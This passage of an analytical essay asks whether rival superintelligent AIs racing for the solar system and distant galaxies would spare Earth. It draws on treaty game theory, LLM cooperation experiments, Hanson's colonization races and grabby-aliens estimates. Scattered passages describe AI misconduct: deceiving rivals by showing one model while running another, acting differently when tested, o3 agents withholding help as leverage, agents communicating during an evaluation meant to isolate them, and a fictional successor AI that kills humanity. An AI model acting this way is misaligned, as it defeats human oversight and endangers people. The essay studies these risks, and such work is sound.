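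*Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasizes that the programs don't have to be copies. One alternative, called DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, it says that a formal system can prove a statement if it can prove that the statement would be true if provable. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and the programs find it if they search through long enough proofs. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too.

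AIs that could do this would not need police or repeated dealings, and their treaty would hold however small *k* was. But each would have to be sure that the code it read was actually in control. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, reading code makes no difference, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, an AI might show its rival one model while using another to run its factories. Testing the rival's behaviour would not rule out such deception if the rival could tell when it was being tested.

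Duclaux and colleagues also simulated games in which eight simple programs had only partial information about each other, and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that information removed. In one set of runs, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent it would choose to cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. An AI that valued Earth at a billionth would need to be almost that certain, because it could accept only a one-in-450-million chance of betrayal. These programs were tiny compared with large neural networks, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

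Rival AIs could also end the race by building a joint successor with a mixture of their goals and handing their industries over to it. The handover would be risky, because an AI that secretly kept some factories would have an advantage over one that gave up everything. In one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario, an American AI and a Chinese AI replace themselves with a joint successor, which later kills humanity. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that AIs would merge, but it illustrates how they could make peace without sparing humanity.

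### Experiments with language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how today's AI agents behave in much smaller dilemmas. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions. The newer models nearly always defected when they played only once and could not make agreements. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation rational. In the table, 0% means that everyone scored as if all had defected, and 100% means that everyone scored as if all had cooperated.

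| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After higher-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with records of past behaviour | 23% to 32% | not calculated |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

The second column of figures comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common. This competition made the agents less cooperative when they had no arrangement, but much more cooperative when they had a good one. That is encouraging for a treaty with real penalties, but the researchers enforced the contracts themselves, and rival superintelligences would have to find a way to enforce their own.

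The good results for repeated play probably don't carry over. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, the threat of future defection can sustain cooperation if each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another, and they set the chance at 80%. With the treaty game's payoffs and a *k* of a billionth, the AIs would have to expect about 450 million more rounds for that threat to work, but a race for all the resources in reach happens only once.

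Language models can also read strategies written as code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Today's stronger models would presumably do better. But if an AI wrongly trusted its rival 12% of the time, it would have reason to join a treaty to spare Earth only if it valued Earth at more than 6% of everything.

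Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. Some agents were told to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximize their score. In simulated competition on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the score-maximizing agents took over. So being able to read each other's programs made cooperation possible, but did not make it the only stable outcome.

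Greater ability doesn't reliably make agents cooperate either. In an experiment reported in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models were told to maximize their group's total revenue and could help one another without giving anything up. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The private reasoning of the least cooperative agents showed that they understood the task but often chose to withhold help or use it as leverage. Results also depend heavily on the model and the game. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), one Llama model contributed to a shared fund almost 100% of the time, however many past rounds it could see. In a game about trust, another cooperated 54% of the time when it could see one past round and 7% when it could see forty.

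Agents have also cooperated outside such games. METR (2026) reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a single model, so the agents were mostly near-copies with similar tasks. The forum essay *Liquid intelligence* discusses why copies might find it easy to cooperate. An agent that knows its partner reasons exactly as it does can expect the partner to cooperate if it does. Rival AIs built by different developers could not count on this. They would also want different things, whereas the agents in the evaluation could help one another without giving up anything they were competing for.

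### Whether a treaty would include people

Even a binding treaty between the AIs wouldn't have to protect people. If none of the AIs cared about people, they would no longer need to hurry to beat each other, but they still wouldn't have a reason to wait.

If rival AIs could make a binding treaty, one AI that cared about Earth might be enough to save it. Suppose the first of two equal AIs values Earth at a billionth of all resources and the second doesn't value it at all. The second AI would lose less than 10⁻¹¹ of all resources by waiting a month to spare Earth. The first could give it twice that amount and still keep most of the benefit. Earth's survival would therefore depend on the AI that cares most. If the AIs raced instead, one that didn't care could be enough to ruin Earth.

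However, the second AI might demand much more than it would lose by sparing Earth. It could threaten to overheat Earth unless the first AI gave it nearly as much as the first thought Earth was worth. The first would therefore have a motive to hide how much it cared, which is Fearon's problem of private information again. If the second believed that the first would give a millionth when it would really give only a billionth, the second might demand half a millionth and refuse to go lower. The first could truthfully reply that this was too much, but an AI that was able and willing to give that amount would have reason to say the same.

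## Races to settle space from the same starting point

Two AIs that had divided up the solar system could still compete for every other star, and each star would go to whoever reached it first. If getting there first required putting speed above everything else, no AI could slow down to spare Earth without losing the race, however much it wanted to. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how such a race would affect the settlers.

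### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines settlers who spread from star to star by sending out "seeds". A seed lands, builds industry from local material and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first seed to land there keeps it. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nothing travels faster than light.

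If a colony launches *N* seeds and on average one in *A* survives the trip, the colony founds an average of *G* = *N*/*A* new ones. A colony that waits longer before launching has more industry and a larger *N*. A colony that aims at more distant stars loses a larger share of its seeds on the way, which raises *A*. The speed of a lineage is the length of each hop divided by the time between landings, including the time spent building.

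Suppose that each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so every colony founds two more. A lineage that launched earlier, with only 500 seeds, would still replace itself, and it would get slightly further ahead with every hop. After enough hops, only its descendants would be at the frontier. Other lineages could then overtake them by launching fewer seeds sooner, until *G* had fallen to 1. At that point, each colony turns everything it can use quickly into seeds, and on average only one seed survives.

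Frontier settlers would put much of their resources into armour. If the risk per light-year is constant, survival falls exponentially with distance, and a seed that faces half the risk has a survival chance equal to the square root of the original. For example, a chance of one in a trillion becomes one in a million. Settlers would therefore be willing to replace a trillion plain seeds with a million tougher ones, each using a million times the resources.

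This is *commons-burning*, in which settlers spend resources to reach unclaimed territory first until much of the resources' value is gone. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that turns the kindling into "charcoal and ash" but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Settlers at the frontier would have no use for anything that took too long to exploit, which might include most of a star's light.

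Hanson finds that if the risk per light-year is constant, the fastest lineages don't launch until growth at home has begun to slow. While industry is still doubling quickly, the extra seeds gained by waiting for another doubling outweigh the loss from launching later. An AI that followed this strategy would finish most of its growth around the Sun before leaving, so the race would at first be over how fast it could grow there.

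### Settlers who save resources for later

Critics of Hanson's conclusion reply that an AI can spread quickly now and still use its resources for something else later. Suppose one AI wants only to spread and another wants to build something valuable in the galaxies it takes. The second can send the same probes at the same speed, with instructions to start building once there is nothing left to claim. The mass of the extra instructions might slow a probe by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, that probe would arrive less than four days behind the first AI's.

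The same reasoning applies to other kinds of competition. *The strategy-stealing assumption* suggests that people with one set of values can copy most of the ways others gather resources to gain influence. It adds that this works for a majority copying a minority, but not the other way around. An AI with half of the solar system could match its rival's launches, but one with a hundredth could not.

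Copying fails if winning requires an AI to destroy the thing it wants. If burning a whole galaxy made the next probe 1% faster, an AI that cared only about spreading would burn it, while an AI that wanted to use the galaxy would have to choose between using it and keeping up. The second AI could propose that neither burn anything, but a rival that valued expansion for its own sake would gain little by agreeing.

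How much an AI would lose by setting resources aside depends on how many hops it makes from star to star. If a lineage sets aside 0.1% of its resources at each star, and therefore launches 0.1% fewer seeds than a rival lineage, it has about 0.2% fewer colonies than its rival after two hops. After 10,000 hops, enough to cross the Milky Way ten light-years at a time, it has fewer than one colony for every 20,000 of its rival's. Hanson's argument therefore works only if colonization proceeds by many short hops.

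Hanson makes this assumption explicit in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, where no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one voyage, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan doesn't fit that assumption. It sends probes straight from the solar system to every reachable galaxy, and then from the landing site to the stars around it. Selection can change very little in two hops. AIs could also check copies of their goals against one another, so their descendants need not drift towards valuing speed for its own sake.

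Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He also thinks there is only weak selection against leaving a few settlers behind. Those settlers could soon fill the region, and later arrivals would need too many resources to dislodge them. The space behind the frontier might then be full of activity, shaped by whichever settlers happened to stay.

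### How fast a probe can usefully go

Whether an AI would burn a great deal for speed depends on how much speed it could buy. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates this for a civilization that can turn matter entirely into energy. Suppose it sets aside some mass for launches, builds a fraction *f* of it into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. Each kilogram of probe then receives (1 − *f*)/*f* times the energy contained in its own mass. In relativity, the ratio of a moving object's total energy to the energy contained in its mass is called γ, so

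γ = 1 + (1 − *f*)/*f* = 1/*f*

and since *v* = *c*√(1 − 1/γ²), the speed is

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

The table applies this to a trip of a billion light-years, ignoring cosmic expansion.

| Share of the mass turned into energy | Speed, as a share of light speed | Arrival after a light signal sent at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 1.3 billion years |
| 50% | 87% | 155 million years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5 million years |
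| 99% | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 500 years |

The energy needed per kilogram of probe rises about tenfold with each further row, and from 90% onwards the time that could still be saved falls a hundredfold with each row. These percentages refer only to the mass set aside for launches, which could be a very small part of what an AI owns.

Engineering would also limit speed. A probe has to carry fuel to stop at its destination, unless something there slows it down. Even with an ideal rocket that turned all its fuel into light, a probe travelling at 87% of light speed would have to weigh 3.7 times as much as its payload. At 99.5%, it would have to weigh 20 times as much. With the fusion rocket that Sandberg considers, a probe travelling at 87% would have to weigh about 64,000 times as much as its payload.

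Collisions with dust limit how fast small probes can safely travel. Sandberg estimates the limit by comparing the energy of a collision with the energy needed to break every chemical bond in the probe. For a diamond probe that hits a grain of 2.5 micrograms, the maximum speed is about 13% of light speed if the probe weighs 30 grams, 63% if it weighs a kilogram and 99.999% if it weighs a tonne. Interstellar gas also heats probes. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

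An AI that had captured much of the Sun's output would probably reach these limits long before it ran short of energy. With no energy wasted, one day of the Sun's total output could send two one-tonne probes at 99.5% of light speed to each of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are within reach. Energy from a second star would help those probes very little.

Stopping along the way can also extend a probe's range. A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. Sandberg reports that a probe launched once at half of light speed could get about 4 billion light-years away, measured in today's distances, while one that stopped every billion years to accelerate again could get 7.5 billion. This restores some of the hopping between stars that Hanson describes, but hops that last a billion years allow very few generations.

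### Making up for a late start

Over long distances, a slightly faster probe can make up for a late launch. If one probe leaves now at speed *v*₁ and another leaves after a delay *d* at speed *v*₂, the second arrives first over a distance *L* when

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*

Over a billion light-years, a probe travelling at close to light speed can make up for a year's delay by going about one part in a billion faster. Sandberg concludes that delaying a launch can be sensible if technology is still improving. The next table shows what it would take to make up for a one-month delay if the first probe travelled at 80% of light speed.

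| Destination | Extra speed needed | Extra launch energy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 1.6% | 8% |
| A star 50,000 light-years away | 1.3 parts per million | 6 parts per million |
| Andromeda galaxy | 27 parts per billion | 120 parts per billion |
| A galaxy a billion light-years away | 0.07 parts per billion | 0.3 parts per billion |

The last column leaves out the extra fuel for braking. Including it would raise the last figure to about 1.5 parts per billion with fusion rockets. An AI that launched a month late could save that much energy by giving up one or two of every billion distant targets, so it would lose hardly anything by having waited if its rival didn't react.

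#### If the rival reacts

A rival that could see what the late AI was doing might respond in kind. Sandberg considers two groups that leave the same place at the same time, each knowing the other's plans. The group with more resources can send probes of the same mass to the same targets, put more energy into each, and so arrive first everywhere. The weaker group could concentrate on a few targets, but the stronger one could match it there, perhaps leaving some other targets for later. The weaker group's best chance is to hide its choices, pick targets at random or launch early in secret.

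Under these conditions, falling behind in industrial growth is much more damaging than launching late. If industry doubled every year, an AI that paused for a month would have about 6% less energy than its rival. If both put all their energy into probes, and those of the AI that paused travelled at 80% of light speed, the rival's would travel at 81%. The rival's probes would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away nearly 16 million years earlier, and could settle all of it before the others arrived.

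The AI that starts with more resources doesn't always win, because a smaller one can collect more fuel on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives in 240 years. The smaller group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but only 214 if it first spreads to nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch. It has to spend between seven and forty years gathering resources. The larger group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its direct flight a major strategic mistake.

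#### If both sides are at the speed limit

Once both AIs' probes travel as fast as dust, heat and braking allow, a probe that leaves a month late arrives a month late, even after a billion years of travel. This speed limit also weakens the larger AI's advantage, since it can't use its extra energy to go faster.

How much the late AI loses then depends on what counts as a target. If each target is a single star and the first arrival keeps it, the late AI could lose every contested star by a month, provided that both flights take exactly the time planned. Small variations in flight time would make the outcome much less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that arrival times vary by a thousand years, about a millionth of the whole flight. If both AIs travel at the same speed and arrival times are normally distributed, the late AI would still win 49.998% of the contested targets instead of half,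 which would reduce its holdings by about 0.005%.

If the target is a galaxy, the late AI can land at a different star and spread from there, so each AI settles the stars nearest its own landing site. A month's head start moves the border between them by at most half a light-month, in a galaxy that may be 100,000 light-years across. Unless the two probes land very close together, the late AI loses roughly a millionth of what it would have had without the delay. That is about 70,000 times what a lone AI would lose by waiting a month, and an AI willing to give up only a billionth would not accept it.

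The leader could shut its rival out of a galaxy by sending a probe to every star in it, but a one-month lead would not be enough to do this across the reachable universe. Even if the leader used the Sun's whole output for that month with perfect efficiency, it could launch only about a milligram at 87% of light speed towards each of the 10²² stars in reach. Sandberg mentions a possible payload of less than a microgram, but the milligram would also have to include fuel for braking, and dust could easily destroy such a small probe. The same energy would launch about 100 tonnes towards each of the Milky Way's perhaps 100 billion stars.

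So the late AI might lose the Milky Way. A patient AI would then lose one galaxy among billions, but an AI that discounted the future enough to care mainly about nearby stars would lose most of what it wanted. The leader would also have to defend what it reached. Hanson expects defence to be easy once a colony has had a moderate time to develop, but a month-old colony may not have had enough time.

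A short lead could be even more valuable within the solar system. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* agrees with the essay that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first would probably gain a decisive advantage, unless AI development had already decided the contest. Another reader was unsure whether anything specific to settling the solar system would add to the leader's advantage. If the first AI can collect most of the sunlight before its rival builds anything, it may have no competitor left in the race to other galaxies.

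### How much a race would burn

Hanson never estimates what fraction of the resources settlers want would be destroyed in a race, and his model is compatible with a very small one, although his title suggests that most would be lost. If settlers used all the light of a star like the Sun for a thousand years and then moved on, they would have used about a ten-millionth of the light it will give off. All of that star's light, over its whole life, is equivalent to less than 0.1% of its mass, so someone who could later extract energy from matter would find almost all of it still there.

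Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether competition would make AIs waste more resources. One doubted that an AI could gain a larger share of space by burning more, since a tiny fraction of its resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. Another replied that an AI could spend the rest on warships and more settlement ships, and proposed a simple contest to illustrate the danger.

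Two AIs each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. The first spends an amount *a* on the contest, the other spends *b*, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they spent. The first AI ends up with

*U* = (½ − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If it burns slightly more, it loses that amount from its own half and gains *b*/(*a* + *b*)² times that amount from the second galaxy. It should stop when the loss and the gain are equal, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. The AIs are in the same position, so they burn the same amount. Setting *b* = *a* gives 1/(4*a*) = 1, or *a* = ¼. Each burns half of its half-galaxy and finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy evenly, each would have had a full galaxy's worth.

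The result depends on the assumption that extra spending always wins a proportional advantage. If we instead divide the prize in proportion to *a*^*r* and *b*^*r*, where a smaller *r* means that spending makes less difference, each AI spends *r*/4 of a galaxy. If *r* is 0.01, an AI that spent twice as much as its rival would get only 50.2% of the prize, so each spends 0.5% of its holdings instead of half. When both sides are at the speed limit and one working probe is enough to claim a target, *r* is probably small, but it could be large if they have to fight over each star.

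A bigger prize makes the AIs burn more resources, but not necessarily a larger fraction of the total. With *r* equal to 1 and two or more galaxies at stake, each AI would burn everything it started with. If the prize were 20 billion galaxies, they would burn one galaxy between them, or one part in 20 billion. The waste becomes large if settlers repeat the contest in each new galaxy to win the next, because they would then burn half of every galaxy except the last ones. This argument for heavy waste therefore also depends on there being many hops.

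Sandberg's results support the sceptic on speed. He considers probes so fast that they would begin to produce particles when they hit the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. Dust and heat would probably limit probes to much lower speeds. A single solar system could launch probes at 87% of light speed. To launch the faster ones, a civilization would have to gather fuel from a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for the slower probes. That region would contain around 100 million times as much material, or about as much as a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars. He concludes that settling space does not have to waste a significant part of the resources there.

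He allows for an exception that resembles the contest. Two sides at the speed limit might keep launching more probes as "lottery tickets", each hoping one of its own gets through first. Early conflicts could also use up resources that would have been far more valuable later. A third participant in the online discussion once thought Hanson was probably right, but after looking into the question put the chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most resources at about 30%. Nobody seems to have calculated *r* for a real contest, which would require some idea of how AIs would fight over a star.

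The AIs would have the best chance of preventing this before they left. Hanson points out that while growth near the Sun is still fast, those who stay behind can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and the frontier is far away, they can't catch the settlers or threaten them effectively. Two AIs that expected to lose a lot by competing would therefore have a reason to divide the galaxies before launch and to design probes that would keep to the division.

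### Earth's mass and the launch date

Earth would provide very little of the fuel for any of these races. The Sun has about 333,000 times as much mass. If two AIs divided the solar system equally and could turn all of it into energy, an AI that gave up Earth would lose about six millionths of its supply. With probes traveling at 80% of light speed, that loss would delay its arrival at a galaxy a billion light-years away by about 1,700 years. If a month's pause left it with 6% less energy than its rival, the delay would be nearly 16 million years.

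A difference of 1,700 years could still decide a close race, so an AI that needed every kilogram would have a reason to use Earth. But it would also have to burn the Sun, which would kill everyone on Earth even if the AI spared the planet itself. At any realistic speed limit, the probes would need so little energy that using Earth's mass would not change when they arrived.

An AI racing to launch probes would not run short of material to build them either, since Mercury could supply nearly all of it. The AI would want Earth mainly for the factories already there and for the first shipments into space. Once its industry in space could grow without them, it could leave Earth habitable without delaying its launch.

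## What a delay costs against alien civilizations

An alien civilization would start expanding in another galaxy, perhaps millions or billions of years before or after an AI from Earth. How much the AI would lose to that civilization by waiting depends mainly on the distance between them. Astronomers have never seen such a civilization, so every estimate of that distance comes from theory.

### The grabby aliens model

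*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimates. It models *grabby civilizations*, which expand steadily in all directions, visibly change the space they take, and stop only where they meet one another. The model's three parameters are how often these civilizations start, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of a new one rises with time.

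The last parameter depends on an idea from the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 he proposed that life must pass several *hard steps* on the way to a civilization, each so unlikely that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer follows a similar law, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

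On planets where life completes all the hard steps, the steps should be spread about evenly over the habitable period, with a gap of similar length after the last one. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four hard steps. But life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible.

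If the hard-steps model is right, humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear in the distant future, when life there has had much more time to get through the steps. With at least three hard steps and some planets habitable for over a trillion years, humanity would be among the earliest 1% of civilizations.

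Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline for new civilizations to appear. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, and no new civilization can start in space they already hold, then any civilization that finds itself in empty space has to be early.

The paper estimates how often grabby civilizations start by assuming that the present is a typical time for one to start. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that nobody has seen one. In the model, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and slow ones would be visible as patches in the sky, most of which would look much larger than the Moon. A very fast civilization follows close behind its own light, so few observers would see it before it reached them. The paper therefore concludes that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

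They estimate that each civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the density of galaxies they use, a territory that size would have a radius of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 billion light-years, so neighbouring civilizations would have started about 0.5 to 3 billion light-years apart. (Distances in this section are co-moving.) *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, gives a similar distance of around a billion light-years, based on earlier work by Olson.

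With neighbours this close, an AI from Earth would get less than a thousandth of the galaxies it could have reached alone. It would lose the rest whether or not it spared Earth, so the loss from a delay is the fraction of this smaller territory that it would miss by starting later.

### Objections to the model

The main objection is that there may be no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that humans may have appeared late in Earth's history because the environment was unsuitable until then. On this view, complex cells, animals and humans each became reasonably likely once conditions at Earth's surface had changed to suit them. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. If they are right, the timing of humanity's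 appearance needs no special explanation, and the argument from earliness is much weaker.

But the aliens are still far away in a model without hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler model, in which expanding civilizations have started at a constant rate per galaxy since the universe was 4.5 billion years old. If they spread at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. At nearly light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. At the galaxy density Kipping assumes, these civilizations would have started about 1.5 billion light-years apart in the slower case and 15 billion in the faster one. If they were ten times as common in either case, they would have filled 99.9% of the universe, leaving very little empty space for humanity to appear in.

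Kipping points out that this doesn't quite rule out a crowded universe. An infinite universe would always have some empty regions, and a species like ours could only appear in one of them. Even then, the aliens would probably not arrive soon. In Kipping's model with 99.9% of the universe full, an empty place chosen at random today would stay empty for roughly another half a billion years on average.

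Kipping objected that the grabby aliens model assumes the same number of hard steps on every planet. Hanson replies in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that steps vary so much in difficulty that one number of steps is probably far more likely than the others.

Another dispute is about which observers humanity should compare itself with. Lorec argues in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* that the deadline doesn't explain our earliness if grabby civilizations are full of conscious beings. Most observers would then live late in the universe's history, inside grabby territory, and it would still be surprising that we don't. Tristan Cook rebuilt the model and could not reproduce the finding that our early appearance implies grabby civilizations in our future. Hanson responds in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

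The aliens may also be harder to see than Hanson and colleagues assume in their model. An infrared survey called G-HAT looked for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses this evidence against conspicuous civilizations, but suggests that others could expand quietly. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes aliens make are too subtle for us to have noticed, we can't infer their speed from the empty sky. Quiet civilizations could then be slower than Hanson and colleagues estimate, and some could be close by.

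### Estimates from the self-indication assumption

In *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, Olson (2020) reaches broadly similar conclusions without relying on hard steps or on humanity being early. He uses the *self-indication assumption*, under which we should reason as though we were chosen at random from all possible observers. A theory then gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers it predicts in our situation.

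We are a young civilization in an empty region, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Few observers are in this situation if civilizations are very rare, or if expanding civilizations are so common that they have already filled almost all of space. The assumption therefore favours a rate between these extremes. Olson starts out undecided between rates many orders of magnitude apart and ends with a range of about three orders of magnitude.

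If civilizations expand at close to light speed, the average estimate is that one new expanding civilization appears per billion years in a cube of space 11 billion light-years across. If they had been appearing at that rate for five billion years, their homes would be around 6 billion light-years apart. If they expand at half of light speed, the distance would be about 3 billion light-years.

The chance that at least one expanding alien civilization is visible from Earth in principle is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. This is 88% at half of light speed and 27% at nine-tenths. Even if a survey of the whole sky found none, Olson would expect such civilizations to eventually take about 95% of the universe at half of light speed, and over 99% at nine-tenths.

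Olson and Ord's *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) shows that the same assumption favours slow expansion, because slow civilizations leave more empty space for observers like us. The assumption increases the odds that civilizations expand at a tenth of light speed rather than nine-tenths by a factor of 729. It also favours a smaller fraction of civilizations ever expanding.

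These are very strong conclusions to draw from our own existence. In one thought experiment, a philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption keeps betting on the theory with more observers even as experimental evidence against it accumulates. Olson calls the assumption the weakest link in the argument.

So an AI from Earth might have no alien rivals, in which case it would lose only what a lone AI loses by waiting. The rest of this section assumes aliens exist, to see how much they could add to that loss.

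### Where two civilizations meet

Neither Olson nor Hanson and colleagues calculate what a civilization loses by starting a month or a year late, so the figures below are derived from their models.

The geometry comes from Olson's earlier paper on observing an expanding civilization. Olson assumes that two civilizations spread at the same speed and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it. If they start together, the border is a plane halfway between their homes. If one starts later, the border is a hyperboloid that lies closer to its home and bends around it.

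Let the two homes be a distance 2*C* apart, and suppose that the first civilization has already expanded to a radius of 2*A* when the second starts. If the second could reach a distance *r* with nobody in the way, it ends up with a volume of

*V* = π(*C* − *A*)[3*r*²(*C* + *A*) − (*C* − *A*)²(*C* + *A*) + 2*r*³] / 3*C*

Now suppose that both were ready to start at the same moment, but the second waits *T* years. The first has then expanded to a radius of *vT*, so *A* is *vT*/2. If the two homes are close together compared with *r*, the fraction of its territory that the second loses to the first is approximately

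*A*/*C* = *T* / (2*C*/*v*)

The share lost to a delay is roughly the delay divided by the time it takes to travel between the two civilizations' homes.

If two civilizations start expanding at the same time, each can expand into half of the sky. A late start by one bends the border back into something like a wide cone, which closes off a thin slice of the late civilization's half. The slice gets wider with distance, so the late civilization loses about the same fraction of its territory however far it eventually spreads.

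For two civilizations whose homes are a billion light-years apart and that travel at close to the speed of light, the full formula gives a share loss of 0.96 billionths for a one-year delay. The late civilization also loses about 0.18 billionths because distant galaxies recede out of reach. Its total loss is about 1.1 billionths, roughly six times what it would lose without a rival. With a one-month delay, it loses about one part in ten billion.

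Slower expansion reduces the loss, because the travel time is longer. At half of light speed, a one-year delay loses about 0.6 billionths.

#### A neighbour that started earlier

A late starter is more vulnerable. Olson considers a civilization that is about to expand when it sees a neighbour 3 billion light-years away just beginning to expand. That light took billions of years to arrive, and the neighbour's probes have been following close behind it. If the probes travel at 90% of light speed, they have already covered 2.7 billion of the 3 billion light-years.

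| Speed of both civilizations, as a share of light speed | Late starter's territory, as a share of what it would have alone | Fraction of that territory lost by a further year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 0.3 billionths |
| 60% | 27% | 0.6 billionths |
| 90% | 6% | 3 billionths |
| 99% | 0.6% | 33 billionths |

Olson finds that above roughly 75% of light speed, faster travel leaves the late starter with less territory, because its neighbour has had longer to use the extra speed.

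The last column follows nearly the same rule as before, dividing the delay by the time until the rival would reach the late starter's home. If both start together, that time is the travel time between the two homes. At 90% of light speed, the neighbour's frontier would arrive in about 330 million years if nothing stopped it, so a one-year delay gives one divided by 330 million, or about 3 billionths.

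#### Neighbours on every side

In the grabby aliens model, a civilization eventually has neighbours in every direction. Suppose that their frontiers would all meet its own after *M* years, when its territory is a sphere of radius *vM*. If it starts *T* years late, its neighbours keep coming, and they meet at a radius of *v*(*M* − *T*/2). Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the fraction it loses is

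*L*(*T*) ≈ 1.5 × *T*/*M*

For meeting times of 200 million to 2 billion years, this comes to 0.75 to 7.5 billionths per year of delay. That is probably an overestimate, because Hanson and colleagues give the time until the *first* meeting, and the other neighbours would be further away. The recession of distant galaxies adds nothing to this figure, because the neighbours would take those galaxies anyway.

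| Situation | Fraction lost by a one-year delay | Longest wait for an AI that would give up a billionth |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 0.18 billionths | 5.5 years |
| One neighbour a billion light-years away, starting together near light speed | 1.1 billionths | 11 months |
| One neighbour 3 billion light-years away that started earlier, at 90% of light speed | 3 billionths | 4 months |
| Neighbours on every side, meeting in 2 billion years | 0.75 billionths | 16 months |
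| Neighbours on every side, meeting in 200 million years | 7.5 billionths | 7 weeks |

In every row, an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources could accept a month's delay. If it would give up a millionth, it could wait more than a century. But an AI willing to give up only a trillionth might be able to wait just over an hour, compared with two days if it had no rivals.

Aliens could affect the decision if the delay is longer. On the earlier calculation, sparing Earth might delay an AI by seven and a half years if industry doubled every year. A lone AI would lose 1.4 billionths of its resources during that time, and one with neighbours on every side could lose 56 billionths. Aliens could therefore change the decision of an AI willing to give up more than the first share but less than the second to spare Earth. That range is narrow compared with the uncertainty about AI motives,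 and even the larger loss is tiny.

An AI might also avoid most of the loss by sending slightly faster probes, if it was not already at the speed limit.

### What could make a month matter more

#### Wars at the border

If either civilization conquers the other, the border moves from where they met. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilizations would fight or keep peaceful borders, and Olson assumes they neither share galaxies nor fight over them.

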